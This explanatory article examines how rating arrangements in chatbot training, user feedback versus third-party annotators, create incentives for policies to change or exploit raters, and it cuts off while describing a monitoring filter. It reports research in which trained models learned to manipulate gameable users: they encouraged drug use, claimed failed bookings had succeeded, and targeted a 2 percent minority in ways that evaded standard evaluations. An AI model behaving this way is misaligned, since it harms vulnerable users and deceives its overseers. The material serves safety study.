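# Third-party annotators of conversation logs compared with users who rate their own conversations

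## Who rates a conversation and how the rating becomes a training signal

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their behaviour from ratings. A language model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing. Its developers then train it to give the kind of reply that raters prefer. When the raters are people, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A participant rater took part in the conversation being rated. A third-party annotator is a person or model that did not take part and normally has only the transcript, the recorded text of the conversation, to judge from.

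Suppose a bookkeeper at a building firm tells an assistant that she has worked there for six years and has just had another row with her manager, and asks whether she should quit. The assistant answers that six years is long enough to know what she wants, that people seldom regret leaving a job that makes them miserable, and that she should hand in her notice this week. She thanks it and says she has not felt this good in months. The conversation ends after three turns, where a turn is one message from either side. She did not mention that she has about two months' savings, and she does not know that her manager will retire in the spring.

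A woman whom an assistant has advised to quit her job could press the thumbs-up button as soon as she reads the advice and feels relieved, answer a question about the whole chat when she closes it, or rate it months later, once she has found something better or run out of money. She would know different things and feel differently each time. A contractor might read the transcript a week after the chat, with written guidelines on what good advice looks like but no way to ask about her savings. A second language model could score the same transcript against the same guidelines in seconds. Both might notice that the assistant recommended resigning without asking about money, but neither would find out whether she resigned.

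A rater's beliefs, mood, preferences and trust, which together make up the rater state, all affect the rating. When the bookkeeper presses the button, her state is partly a result of the assistant's reply, which produced her relief. The contractor has a rater state too (he may be tired, or have strong views about people who walk out of jobs), but this conversation had not influenced it before he began to read.

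### From a rating to a changed model

The model being trained is called the policy, a rule for choosing replies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how ratings change the policy for InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. About 40 contractors did the rating. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine replies from best to worst. Most of the prompts came from customers who had typed them into a public test page. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse reply.

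Contractors cannot rank every reply that a policy produces in training, so the team fitted a reward model, a second model that scores new replies on the strength of past ratings. It takes a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$. The fitting procedure adjusts those numbers until the gap between two replies predicts how often a rater would prefer the winner $y_w$ to the loser $y_l$:

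$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

Equal scores predict a coin toss, and a gap of one point predicts that the higher-scoring reply wins about 73 percent of the time.

Next comes the policy update. The policy writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. No person rates anything at this stage: Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 prompts without human labels. They also subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_0$, so that the policy $\pi$ was in effect maximising

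$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model is only an estimate, and a policy that wanders far enough will find replies that score well for bad reasons. After the update the developer can collect ratings of the new policy's replies, fit a new reward model and go round again.

An episode is one complete conversation, treated as a unit in training. For InstructGPT, each episode consisted of one prompt and one reply. If the bookkeeper's question had been among the prompts, her thanks and anything she wrote afterwards would not have affected the reward.

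Ratings from the public do not fit this recipe directly, because a thumbs-up applies to a single reply and doesn't compare it with another. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one solution, tested at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a reply to leave a heart, and roughly one message in a thousand gets one. The team assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10 percent, and trained a classifier to estimate the chance of a heart from the reply, the prompt and up to ten turns of earlier conversation. The policy update combined this classifier with two reward models based on annotators' judgements, one for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and one for safety (0.3). In a live test, a model trained with a weight of 0.1 on hearts received 9.7 percent more of them than a model trained without that signal, and a model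 trained with a weight of 0.3 received 28 percent more.

Even here, the classifier that scores the policy's replies uses only the text of the conversation to predict how a participant would react. This counts as training on participant ratings because the hearts come from people who were in the conversation.

A developer can also train on ratings without a reward model. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained the policy directly on conversations labeled thumbs-up or thumbs-down, using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which doesn't require paired comparisons. They then gathered conversations with the updated policy and repeated the cycle, with language models playing the users.

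### Participation, timing and the kind of rater

Designers of a rating system choose whether the rater took part in the conversation, whether the rater is a human or a model, and whether the rating happens at each turn, at the end, or some time later. These choices can vary independently, but they are easy to confuse because the familiar contrast between a user's instant thumbs-up and a contractor's later reading changes both participation and timing. If the contractor thinks worse of the resignation advice than the bookkeeper did that evening, the reason may be that he wasn't part of the conversation, or only that he judged it later and more calmly. Asking the bookkeeper to rate the advice again a week later would help to separate these explanations.

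The InstructGPT contractors were human third-party annotators who judged after the fact. They were instructed to infer what the customer wanted and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that labellers could misread what a prompt's author meant. For a time they also had labellers mark replies as "potentially harmful", but they stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Both difficulties arose because the labellers had only a prompt and a reply to read.

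In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had crowdworkers rate their own conversations with a model. Workers could chat about any text-based task they liked. At each of the model's turns, the worker saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four such choices, each of which shaped the rest of the conversation. In a second group of conversations, workers tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. In the last phase of data collection, which lasted about five weeks, the team retrained its models roughly weekly and gave workers the new versions to chat with.

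These workers took part in the conversations they rated, but they were not quite users, because a crowdworker who asks whether to quit a job may not be facing that decision and is paid whichever reply he picks. Taking part did not make them well informed either. The team told them that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred replies with web links that did not work.

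The workers' earlier experience could also affect their later ratings, because the team kept a selected group throughout the project and these workers used successive versions of the model. When a later comparison of models showed smaller gaps than an earlier one, Bai and colleagues suggested that the workers' expectations might have changed, since most had grown used to better models. This was one of several conjectures, and they did not test it. They thought a change in how the models generated text was the more likely cause.

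Users give hearts and thumbs when they feel like it. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where users bond with the AI. People often use one to end a chat warmly, so a heart on a single reply can be a rating of the whole conversation. Han and colleagues also listed signals that users never intend as ratings, such as continuing the conversation or coming back the next day. They chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with users staying. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5 percent higher odds for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and coming back is weak evidence that a user was well served, since the bookkeeper might return because the advice worked or because she is now unemployed and anxious.

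A model can act as the user who rates the conversation or as a third-party annotator. Williams and colleagues used a simulated user that took part in the conversation and also supplied the feedback. xAI reported in *Grok 4.1* (2025) that it had used reasoning models outside the conversation as reward models, to judge replies for qualities with no checkable right answer, such as style, personality and helpfulness. It did not disclose what instructions it gave those models or whether it had first fitted them to human ratings.

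| Arrangement | Did the rater take part? | When does the rating happen? | Human or model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT labellers (Ouyang and colleagues) | No | Afterwards, on single replies | Human |
| Crowdworkers in chat (Bai and colleagues) | Yes | At each turn, before the chat goes on | Human |
| Hearts from the public (Han and colleagues) | Yes | When the user likes, often at the close | Human |
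| Simulated users (Williams and colleagues) | Yes | During the conversation | Model |
| Reasoning models as judges (xAI) | No | Once the reply exists, during training | Model |

### What developers collect now

Developers' documents from 2025 and 2026 show both kinds of rater still in use, usually together. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on reward signals from a variety of sources, whose relative weights shape the result. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days, added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI also tests candidate models on a small share of its users before release, using their thumbs ratings and their choices between two replies shown side by side.

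Pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button also releases the transcript. According to OpenAI's help page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a rating allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training in general. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years after a user presses a thumb, and that it may train models on this feedback. Anthropic first removes the link to the user's identity, and it does not combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. This protects privacy, but it also means that a researcher working from those records alone could not follow how one person's ratings change from one conversation to the next.

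Anthropic also still pays for judgements. Its *System Card* (2026), published in May with Claude Opus 4.8, reports that the company uses crowd workers from outside platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It does not specify whether these workers chat with the model, as the workers of 2022 did, or read what others wrote. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning and confirms that the company trained on user interactions. The chats it may use include those that users submit through the thumbs and feedback buttons.

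Permission to train on a conversation is weak evidence that the user's rating becomes a training signal, since a developer may use the text and ignore the rating, or use the rating only to choose conversations for an annotator to review. Of these documents, only Meta's research paper gives the weight of user ratings relative to those of third-party annotators. AIAL found in *Claude Opus 5*, its independent evaluation of Anthropic's disclosure, that the company describes its training data mostly at a high level. The documents support the conclusion that large developers collect both kinds of rating, but any guess about which counts for more in a particular model is much less certain.

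Developers have reasons to want both user feedback and third-party annotation. Williams and colleagues pointed out that user feedback costs the provider nothing, serves its commercial interest in satisfied users and could help tailor replies to the individual. Han and colleagues added that annotators who follow a rulebook may not share ordinary users' priorities. But their own model, which predicted whether a user would send a heart, sometimes gave proper refusals low scores because people seldom send a heart after a refusal. They relied on the safety model, which was trained on annotators' judgments, to correct for this.

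When users rate their own conversations, the policy can change a user's state of mind at one turn and be rewarded for it at a later turn or in the next conversation. The argument for using third-party annotators is that it prevents this. However, the text can still persuade annotators regardless of the quality of the advice, and they lack direct access to what the user felt, knew, wanted and later found out.

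## Persistent state: what a separate annotator removes

Rater state is persistent when the policy changes it at one point and the change affects ratings the person gives later. Suppose the assistant had opened by telling the bookkeeper that cautious people waste their lives, and she had come to agree. Two turns later, she would judge its advice to resign by a standard the assistant had given her. The change need not be harmful. An assistant that explains how notice periods work also changes how she will judge its next reply.

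### A standard of evaluation that can move

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a single reward function that scores each step. A single reward function leaves no room for a rater whose standards shift. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, therefore defined a dynamic-reward MDP as the tuple

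$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

In a chat, a state $s$ in $\mathcal{S}$ is the conversation so far and an action $a$ in $\mathcal{A}$ is a reply. $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person might be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ corresponds to rater state and includes anything that affects how she evaluates a step. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the joint probability of the next conversation state and the next cognitive state, so a reply can change the person's cognitive state as well as the conversation.

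Persistent state now has an exact meaning. A reply $a_t$ creates it if, at some later step $u$ where the person gives a rating,

$$P(\theta_u \mid a_t) \neq P(\theta_u \mid a_{\text{noop}})$$

where $a_{\text{noop}}$ means doing nothing, and if the difference in $\theta_u$ would lead her to score the same step differently. Carroll and colleagues use the same comparison with inaction to define influence in general. Persistent state is narrower, because an assistant can change a user in ways that no later rating picks up.

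One might object that the extra machinery is unnecessary. Why not treat the person's state of mind as one more fact about the world, and write a single reward function that takes it into account? Carroll and colleagues answer that this either leaves open which $\theta$ should score each step or quietly settles on the $\theta$ of the moment. That choice matters a great deal. Over a conversation of $H$ steps, it could be any of these:

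$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \qquad U_{\text{privileged}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta^*}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The real-time objective scores each step by the person's standard at that step. The final objective scores every step by the standard she ends up with, and the initial objective by the one she started with. The privileged objective uses a single standard $\theta^*$ that someone has chosen as correct, which the person may never hold.

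### Which objective each rating arrangement resembles

If a user rates every reply and the system is trained to maximize the total rating over the conversation, the training objective is close to the real-time objective. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues did not know of this being common practice. If she rates the whole conversation when she closes it, the training objective is closer to the final objective. The initial objective applies when a developer first asks a user what she wants, fits a reward model to her answers, and then trains the policy on long simulated conversations scored by that model.

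A third-party annotator brings a standard from outside the conversation. If he applied it unchanged to every turn, training on his ratings would amount to the privileged objective, with his own state as $\theta^*$. But his opinion may change as he reads, so Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF based on people who watch or read a model's output to the final objective, with the final state being the annotator's rather than that of anyone in the conversation. They note that the direct incentive is then to influence the annotator, though replies that influence him may also influence the user.

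These matches are also loose because they assume that the recorded state reveals the rater's $\theta$, that people's minds change in similar ways, and that training covers enough starting points. A user's history may contain a good deal of information about her frame of mind, but a transcript normally contains nothing about the contractor who will read it. When the assumptions fail, the fitted reward model averages over many people in different moods. Carroll and colleagues compare this to a privileged objective whose $\theta^*$ is an arbitrary mixture that nobody ever had.

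The length of the episode matters as much as the choice of rater. InstructGPT's training scored one reply at a time. If each step is a conversation turn, that resembles what Carroll and colleagues call the myopic objective, which maximises $R_{\theta_t}$ for the next reply and ignores everything after it. Training this way doesn't reward a policy for changing the user's mind if the benefit comes two turns later, so there would be little incentive for a separate annotator to remove.

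It can be hard to tell whether a system is myopic, though. In 2016 YouTube's recommender greedily picked each video to maximise predicted watch time over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if such a predictor is accurate enough and the operator keeps refitting it on the data the system generates, the system approaches the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would have found. By the same reasoning, a chatbot trained one reply at a time to maximise the predicted chance that the user returns next week has an effective horizon of a week.

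### Bob and the conspiracy content

Carroll and colleagues describe an imaginary user, Bob. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. He scores each showing at −100 under his original outlook and at +100 once converted.

The figures for doing nothing come from a second example, an AI personal trainer, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to Bob's case. In that example, doing nothing earns +10 under the original standard and −100 under the changed one. These figures fit their remark that influencing Bob becomes worthwhile from the third step. With real-time rating, the system would get 0 for influence and 20 for inaction over two turns, and 100 for influence and 30 for inaction over three.

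Over five turns, the four kinds of rating come out as follows.

| Who rates, and by what standard | Conspiracy content on all five turns | Nothing on all five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, at each turn | −100 + 4 × 100 = +300 | 5 × 10 = +50 |
| Bob, rating every turn at the end | 5 × 100 = +500 | +50 |
| An annotator who keeps Bob's original standard | 5 × (−100) = −500 | +50 |
| An annotator won over by reading | 5 × 100 = +500 | +50 |

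When Bob rates each turn, his first rating is a protest that loses the system 100 points, but his ratings after the content has changed his outlook more than make up for the loss. Having him rate only at the end is worse, because no rating then records his original objection. The problem can arise even in a single turn, where the system earns +100 by showing him the content and asking for a rating afterwards, but +10 by leaving him alone. A cooling-off period before the rating would help only if Bob returned to his original outlook during it.

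If the annotator keeps Bob's original standard, the best policy is to leave Bob alone. The −500 requires an annotator who starts with that standard and still holds it after reading the transcript. A contractor who already believed the conspiracy theories would award +500 without being persuaded, and would score inaction at −500. One who came to believe them from the transcript would also award +500. Bob's protection in this example therefore comes from a standard that the policy cannot change, not from the annotator being a third party.

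### Long horizons

Bob's case has a general counterpart. Carroll and colleagues consider a finite dynamic-reward MDP with two cognitive states and deterministic transitions, in which only a particular action can change the person's mind and the change is irreversible. Each step is scored by the person's standard at the time. Suppose that, after the change, some policy earns a long-run average reward per step that is more than $\epsilon > 0$ above the best average available without ever causing the change. Then, for a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises total real-time reward will cause the change.

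The proof depends on the initial loss being finite while the gains keep accumulating. The system takes a fixed number of steps, and loses a fixed amount of reward, to reach the point where it can exert its influence. From then on, its advantage grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so it eventually exceeds any initial loss. Bob falls outside the theorem because doing nothing turns him back, but his protest also involves a fixed initial loss followed by gains that accumulate.

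Suppose a developer trains an assistant on participant ratings, to maximize the sum of all the ratings the bookkeeper gives over several years. If some permanent change in her, such as becoming less critical or more dependent on being agreed with, would make her average rating even slightly higher than it could be without the change, however well the assistant served her, then the optimal policy brings that change about. The theorem holds even if she would hate the idea today, and whether or not the change makes her happier.

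The theorem does not establish how long the horizon must be or whether training would actually produce the optimal policy. Real changes of mind also wear off. Still, the result shows that a user's early objections are not a safeguard on their own, because later gains can always outweigh a finite penalty. The theorem does not apply to an annotator who starts each reading afresh, because the changed state never carries over into the next rating.

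Annotators who start afresh with each log have a drawback. A user's persistent state lets a policy benefit from changing her standards, but it also lets her rate the policy lower after it disappoints her. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, clickbait earns a high rating at first but leaves the user disillusioned, and she then rates everything lower. A policy trained on her real-time ratings with a long enough horizon therefore avoids clickbait for most of the conversation. If every item is scored by her initial, trusting standard, clickbait is always optimal. An annotator who reads every log with fresh trust could also fail to penalize it.

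### The argument, premise by premise

Write $\tau$ for a transcript, $\phi$ for the annotator's state when he begins to read it, and $g(\tau,\phi)$ for the rating he gives. The argument for a separate annotator then runs:

1. The annotator starts each reading in a state that the policy has not shaped, so $\phi$ does not depend on the policy's earlier replies.
2. The rating depends only on $\tau$ and $\phi$.
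3. Therefore the policy can affect the rating only through the text of $\tau$, and a change it makes in a rater now earns it nothing in later ratings.

The reasoning is valid if "later" means later readings, but it needs a qualification within a single reading. Suppose the contractor scores each turn as he reads down the page. A confident opening could lower his guard, and he would still be less guarded when he scored turn five. That state would persist for the length of the transcript, much as Bob's persisted for the length of the conversation. The developer could avoid this by having different people score separate turns, though they would find the conversation harder to follow. More commonly, an annotator gives one overall judgement, so there is no later rating to inflate. The remaining problem is that the text may persuade the annotator, as in the bottom row of Bob's table.

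Under these premises, a change in the user's mind can't directly affect the reward. If the assistant convinces the bookkeeper that caution is cowardice, her new belief no longer raises the score directly, because the contractor gives the score. Her replies may still reflect that belief, and the contractor reading the transcript will see a grateful woman who has made up her mind.

Freezing a reward model does not by itself remove the effect of users' persistent state. The model stays fixed while the policy trains, but if it was fitted to users' ratings, it can learn how users rate after particular kinds of conversation. If users tend to send hearts after an assistant has flattered them, a classifier that reads earlier turns, as Han and colleagues' does, can give a higher score to a reply that follows flattery, and a policy trained over several turns could exploit that pattern. The scores would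 then still reflect the persistent state of past users. Whether a frozen model avoids this problem depends on whether the original ratings came from people whose state the conversation had changed.

### Do annotators start afresh?

Annotators seldom read only one log, and a contractor may read hundreds in a month, many of them from successive versions of the same model. In their account of annotation, Carroll and colleagues explicitly assume that annotators "reset" to a common starting state before each output, and they suggest that annotation guidelines might help bring this about. Studies of other labelling tasks give reason to doubt that the reset is complete.

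People often label the same text differently the second time. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators labelled attempts at social influence in the same texts before and after the main part of the work. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.442, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. Experts averaged 0.514 and non-experts 0.394. The annotators also got faster, from 6.56 minutes per text to 5.86. Some of the disagreement may reflect improvement, since annotators who learned something between the rounds should change a few labels. The experts did agree slightly more with one another in the second round, but the non-experts did not.

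*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, included hidden repeats of items that two annotators had already labelled. These annotators were steadier, with the first keeping the same label on 61 of 80 repeats and the second on 67. But the second annotator's use of the label "annoying" rose from 5.6 percent in one batch to 10.0 percent in another, on items from the same year. The annotator had labelled the batches on different days, and the rate was flat within each batch. It therefore seems more likely that the annotator started each day at a different level than that the labelling drifted gradually.

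Annotators can also form habits as they work. Three people who labelled the sentiment of tweets for *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) gave longer runs of the same label in later batches, and the median gap between their labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9. The gaps were nearly identical whether or not the annotators agreed on a tweet, so speed did not clearly cause bad labels. The longer runs may reflect a habit forming, or later batches may have contained more tweets of one kind.

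Drift of this sort does not give the policy an incentive to change the rater. If a contractor is harsher on Tuesdays, his ratings are less reliable, but no reply could have earned a better score by making him harsher. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes measuring temporal consistency, the share of repeated items to which a rater gives the same answer at two times, and treats low values as a sign that the rater had no settled attitude. On that reading, many changed labels come from raters who never had a firm view, rather than from the policy changing their minds.

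Comparing replies also offers some protection against drift. The formula that turns rankings into a reward model uses only the gap between two scores, so if the contractor has become more generous to every reply, both scores rise equally and the gap doesn't change. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* relies on similar reasoning. Its items appeared in random order, so drift affected the groups under comparison about equally. Drift does more damage when it changes which qualities an annotator favours. If the contractor has come to prefer confident replies, the more confident of the two will gain an advantage.

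Drift would violate the first premise only if the policy's own output caused it. The only suggestive evidence from chatbot training is Bai and colleagues' untested conjecture that their crowdworkers came to expect more as the models improved. Those crowdworkers took part in the conversations themselves, but someone who only read logs from successive models could adjust in the same way. A proper test would have one group of annotators read a week of logs from an older model and another group read a week of logs from a newer one, then have both groups rate the same conversations. The three labelling studies did not vary what annotators had read beforehand, so they cannot show whether the policy's output causes drift.

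Even if a reply can make an annotator rate later transcripts more leniently, a policy would have trouble exploiting this, because training normally credits a reply only with its own score. Developers can further weaken the link between a reply and later ratings by shuffling logs among many annotators. The link is much tighter when users rate their own conversations, because the same person whose mind the assistant changed at turn one rates turn five.

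Annotators may also use the product at home. A contractor who talks to the assistant every evening may come to regard its manner as normal and judge logs accordingly. The policy has then shaped $\phi$ through conversations outside the logs he reads. This influence is slow and spread over a whole population, so the policy could hardly target it with an individual reply, but it could still bias the standard in favour of whatever the deployed model already does.

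Refitting the reward model makes this bias more serious. While a reward model stays frozen, changes in its annotators don't affect the score. Once the developer collects new ratings and fits a new model, any taste that the last policy produced in the annotators enters the new model. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about users, that retraining may not undo an influence because aPerson who has been won over will sincerely ask for more of the same. Annotators who had grown used to flattery could likewise keep endorsing it in every round, which would make it as hard to remove as if a policy had planned it.

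A language model that scores each transcript in a new context comes closest to a true reset, because it carries nothing over from the previous log. It still has its own scoring tendencies, and its developer may later replace it or update it on the policy's outputs, which raises the same questions as refitting. But as long as the model stays fixed, the first premise holds almost by construction.

The second premise, that nothing else affects the rating, depends on procedure. It fails if the annotator sees a user's earlier thumbs-up, reads several chats by the same person in a row, or talks to colleagues about a model's reputation. A developer can prevent most of this. The premise also allows $\tau$ to change the annotator during reading, so the argument provides no protection against a persuasive transcript.

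The evidence suggests that annotators' standards change over time, but it doesn't show that a policy can steer them to increase its later reward. The first premise is best treated as an approximation that holds well for a single training round with shuffled logs and less well over several rounds with the same annotators. Even then, a separate annotator is a large improvement on users rating their own conversations in long-horizon training, where the policy's influence on the rater is part of the setup.

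### Influence on the user that remains

A policy may change a user for reasons other than an incentive to change the rater. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't doing anything about it. If his AI assistant motivates him, he will become a poet and find that he dislikes the life.

The best policy by Derek's initial standard is to push him into poetry and keep encouraging him for ever, even though his own real-time rating of that life would be −10 at every step. Fixing the standard removes the reward for changing how Derek rates, but the policy still changes him because the outcome his initial standard values most requires it.

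The same could happen with a third-party annotator who admires ambition. He would rate the transcripts in which the assistant spurs Derek on highly, and his own standards would not change. Both premises of the argument would hold. In the bookkeeper's case, a contractor with strong views about bad managers might reward the advice to resign for the same reason, and the bookkeeper's new contempt for caution would be a side effect of advice he approved of. Carroll and colleagues count such side effects as influence because, they argue, successful optimisation will change the person whether or not the policy gains from the change itself.

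It is also not obvious that a fixed standard should always win. In the personal trainer example, an assistant can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired. She doesn't want the nudge at the time, but once energised she is glad of it and wants the assistant to nudge her even when she is tired. Her example uses the same numbers as Bob's. An annotator who held to their original standards would have the assistant leave both of them alone, though many people would welcome the change in Diana and deplore the change in Bob. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not reveal whose standard ought to count. Choosing an outside annotator selects a standard without showing that it is the right one.

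A developer can instead limit the system's influence on users directly. One objective that Carroll and colleagues propose maximises real-time reward on the condition that the user's cognitive states evolve as they would have if the system had done nothing. That rules out teaching as well as manipulation, and in most of their examples the only policy it permits is inaction. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) sets a looser limit. It compares the user's preferences under the system with how they would have developed under a baseline policy, then caps both the total shift and the shift at any single step, so the assistant could still help a user change her mind within those limits.

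To enforce such a budget, the developer must estimate how the user's preferences are changing and how they would have changed otherwise. A contractor's rating of a transcript provides neither estimate. The bookkeeper could at least report, before and after the chat, how much she values a steady income.

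## What the model can learn about its rater

A policy can get higher ratings from the bookkeeper by using what it can infer about her, without changing her. Her first message shows that she is upset with her manager and may want permission to leave, so encouragement is likely to please her. Another user might ask the same question but add that he wants to hear the case against resigning. An assistant trained on both users' ratings can learn to distinguish them by their words and give each the answer they will rate highly.

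A cue is anything in the policy's input that makes some rater states more likely than others. It could be a phrase, a topic, a reaction to an earlier reply, or a note that the assistant stored after a previous chat. Write $x$ for everything the policy can see, and keep $\theta$ for the user's rater state and $\phi$ for the annotator's. Then, normally,

$$P(\theta \mid x) \neq P(\theta) \qquad \text{but} \qquad P(\phi \mid x) = P(\phi)$$

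The equation on the right holds as long as the developer picks the annotator at random.

To benefit from persistent state, the policy has to change the rater in a way that helps it later. A cue can help the policy even in a conversation with one reply and one rating, because the policy only has to fit its reply to the state the rater is already in.

Williams and colleagues call a user gameable if harmful means can lead that user to give positive feedback. Suppose that encouraging a bad decision earns $a$ points more than sound advice from a gameable user, and $b$ points less from anyone else. If $p$ is the probability, given the cues, that this user is gameable, the harmful reply pays when

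$$p\,a > (1-p)\,b$$

If 2 percent of users are gameable and the policy has no cues to identify them, the harmful reply raises expected reward only if $a$ is more than 49 times $b$, so these users would hardly affect what the policy learns. But suppose that 98 percent of gameable users write a certain phrase and only 1 percent of other users do. A user who writes it then has about a two-thirds chance of being gameable, and the harmful reply raises expected reward even if $a$ and $b$ are equal.

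### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether training alone would produce such strategies. They built four kinds of conversation, called environments, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write roughly 128,000 different openings for them. The main model they trained was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. The same model usually supplied the user's ratings, but GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, supplied them in the action-advice environment, where Llama was not realistic enough.

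| Environment | Turns | What the simulated user rewarded | What the policy learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | 1 | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking or stealing | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking-assistance | 2 | Hearing nothing about a failed booking | Claim success, ignore the failure, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Action-advice | 2 | A good experience after trying something risky | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
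| Political-questions | 1 | Agreement with the user's ideology | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Their training with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) went as follows:

1. The current policy holds a batch of conversations with simulated users.
2. The feedback model rates each reply from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives to each.
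3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. KTO makes the policy's replies in the thumbs-up group more likely and those in the thumbs-down group less likely.
5. The updated policy holds new conversations, and the cycle repeats until the ratings stop rising.

Random sampling produces some slightly better-rated replies, and each round of training builds on those, so the policy can learn to manipulate users without being instructed to. When every user was gameable, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

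The environments made some of this easy. The booking tool always failed, and the policy's instructions stated that users could not see error messages. In action-advice, users who took the risk always enjoyed it. Williams and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic. They claim only that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, and they do not estimate how often it would.

Action-advice also mixes cues with persistent state, because the user's good mood after taking the risk raises later ratings. Therapy-talk is a cleaner test because the conversation has only one reply, so the policy can earn a higher rating only by working out what this user already wants.

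### Two gameable users in a hundred

Many real people who confide in a therapy chatbot would rather hear a hard truth than have it approve of their drinking. Williams and colleagues therefore ran therapy-talk with a mix of gameable users and others. The opening of each conversation included notes on the user's age, job, history and character traits, like those an assistant with a memory might keep. Gameable users had traits that suggested gullibility or too much dependence on the chatbot, while the others had traits that suggested independence. The feedback model had different instructions for each group. In conversations about overspending, for example, gameable users wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision, while the others wanted it to tell them to stop.

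When only 2 percent of users were gameable, the policy still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the group got smaller.

In one comparison from a run with 10 percent gameable users, changing a single trait in the notes about a user changed the policy's advice. The user is a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days and is afraid of falling asleep at work. When the notes describe him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the policy tells him to take a small hit. When they describe him as willing to examine what his addiction has done to his family, the policy offers to help him plan a week without the drug. The rest of the notes and his message are identical.

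Williams and colleagues ran further tests to see whether the policy could target gameable users without a cue as obvious as the word "gullible". Half the users in these runs were gameable. In one run, the only difference between the groups was their favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The policy learned to use this arbitrary cue faster than it had learned to use gullibility. The researchers suggest that calling a user gullible may have made a safety-trained model more careful at first.

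In another run, both groups sent identical first messages, so the policy could tell them apart only by how they responded. It learned to do so crudely, behaving harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with the others. Williams and colleagues expect these figures to depend on how common gameable users are. If half the population is gameable and $a$ equals $b$, a policy with no information about a user neither gains nor loses on average from a harmful reply, so even slight evidence that the user is gameable can make one worthwhile. If only 2 percent were gameable, the policy would need much stronger evidence. The headline result therefore depends on notes that separated the groups clearly, and the runs with weak cues do not show that a policy could pick out such a small minority without those notes.

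Targeting also makes the harm hard to find. Williams and colleagues gave their models standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The model trained with 2 percent gameable users scored about the same as before training, presumably because the test questions did not contain the cue. A random sample of 100 of its therapy logs would include, on average, two conversations with gameable users.

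### A second model that reads the conversations

If harmful advice is obvious on the page, an outside reader should be able to stop the policy from learning it. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove any harmful ones before training. They tried four variants:

- The reader had a short, general instruction to decide whether the assistant's behaviour was harmful.
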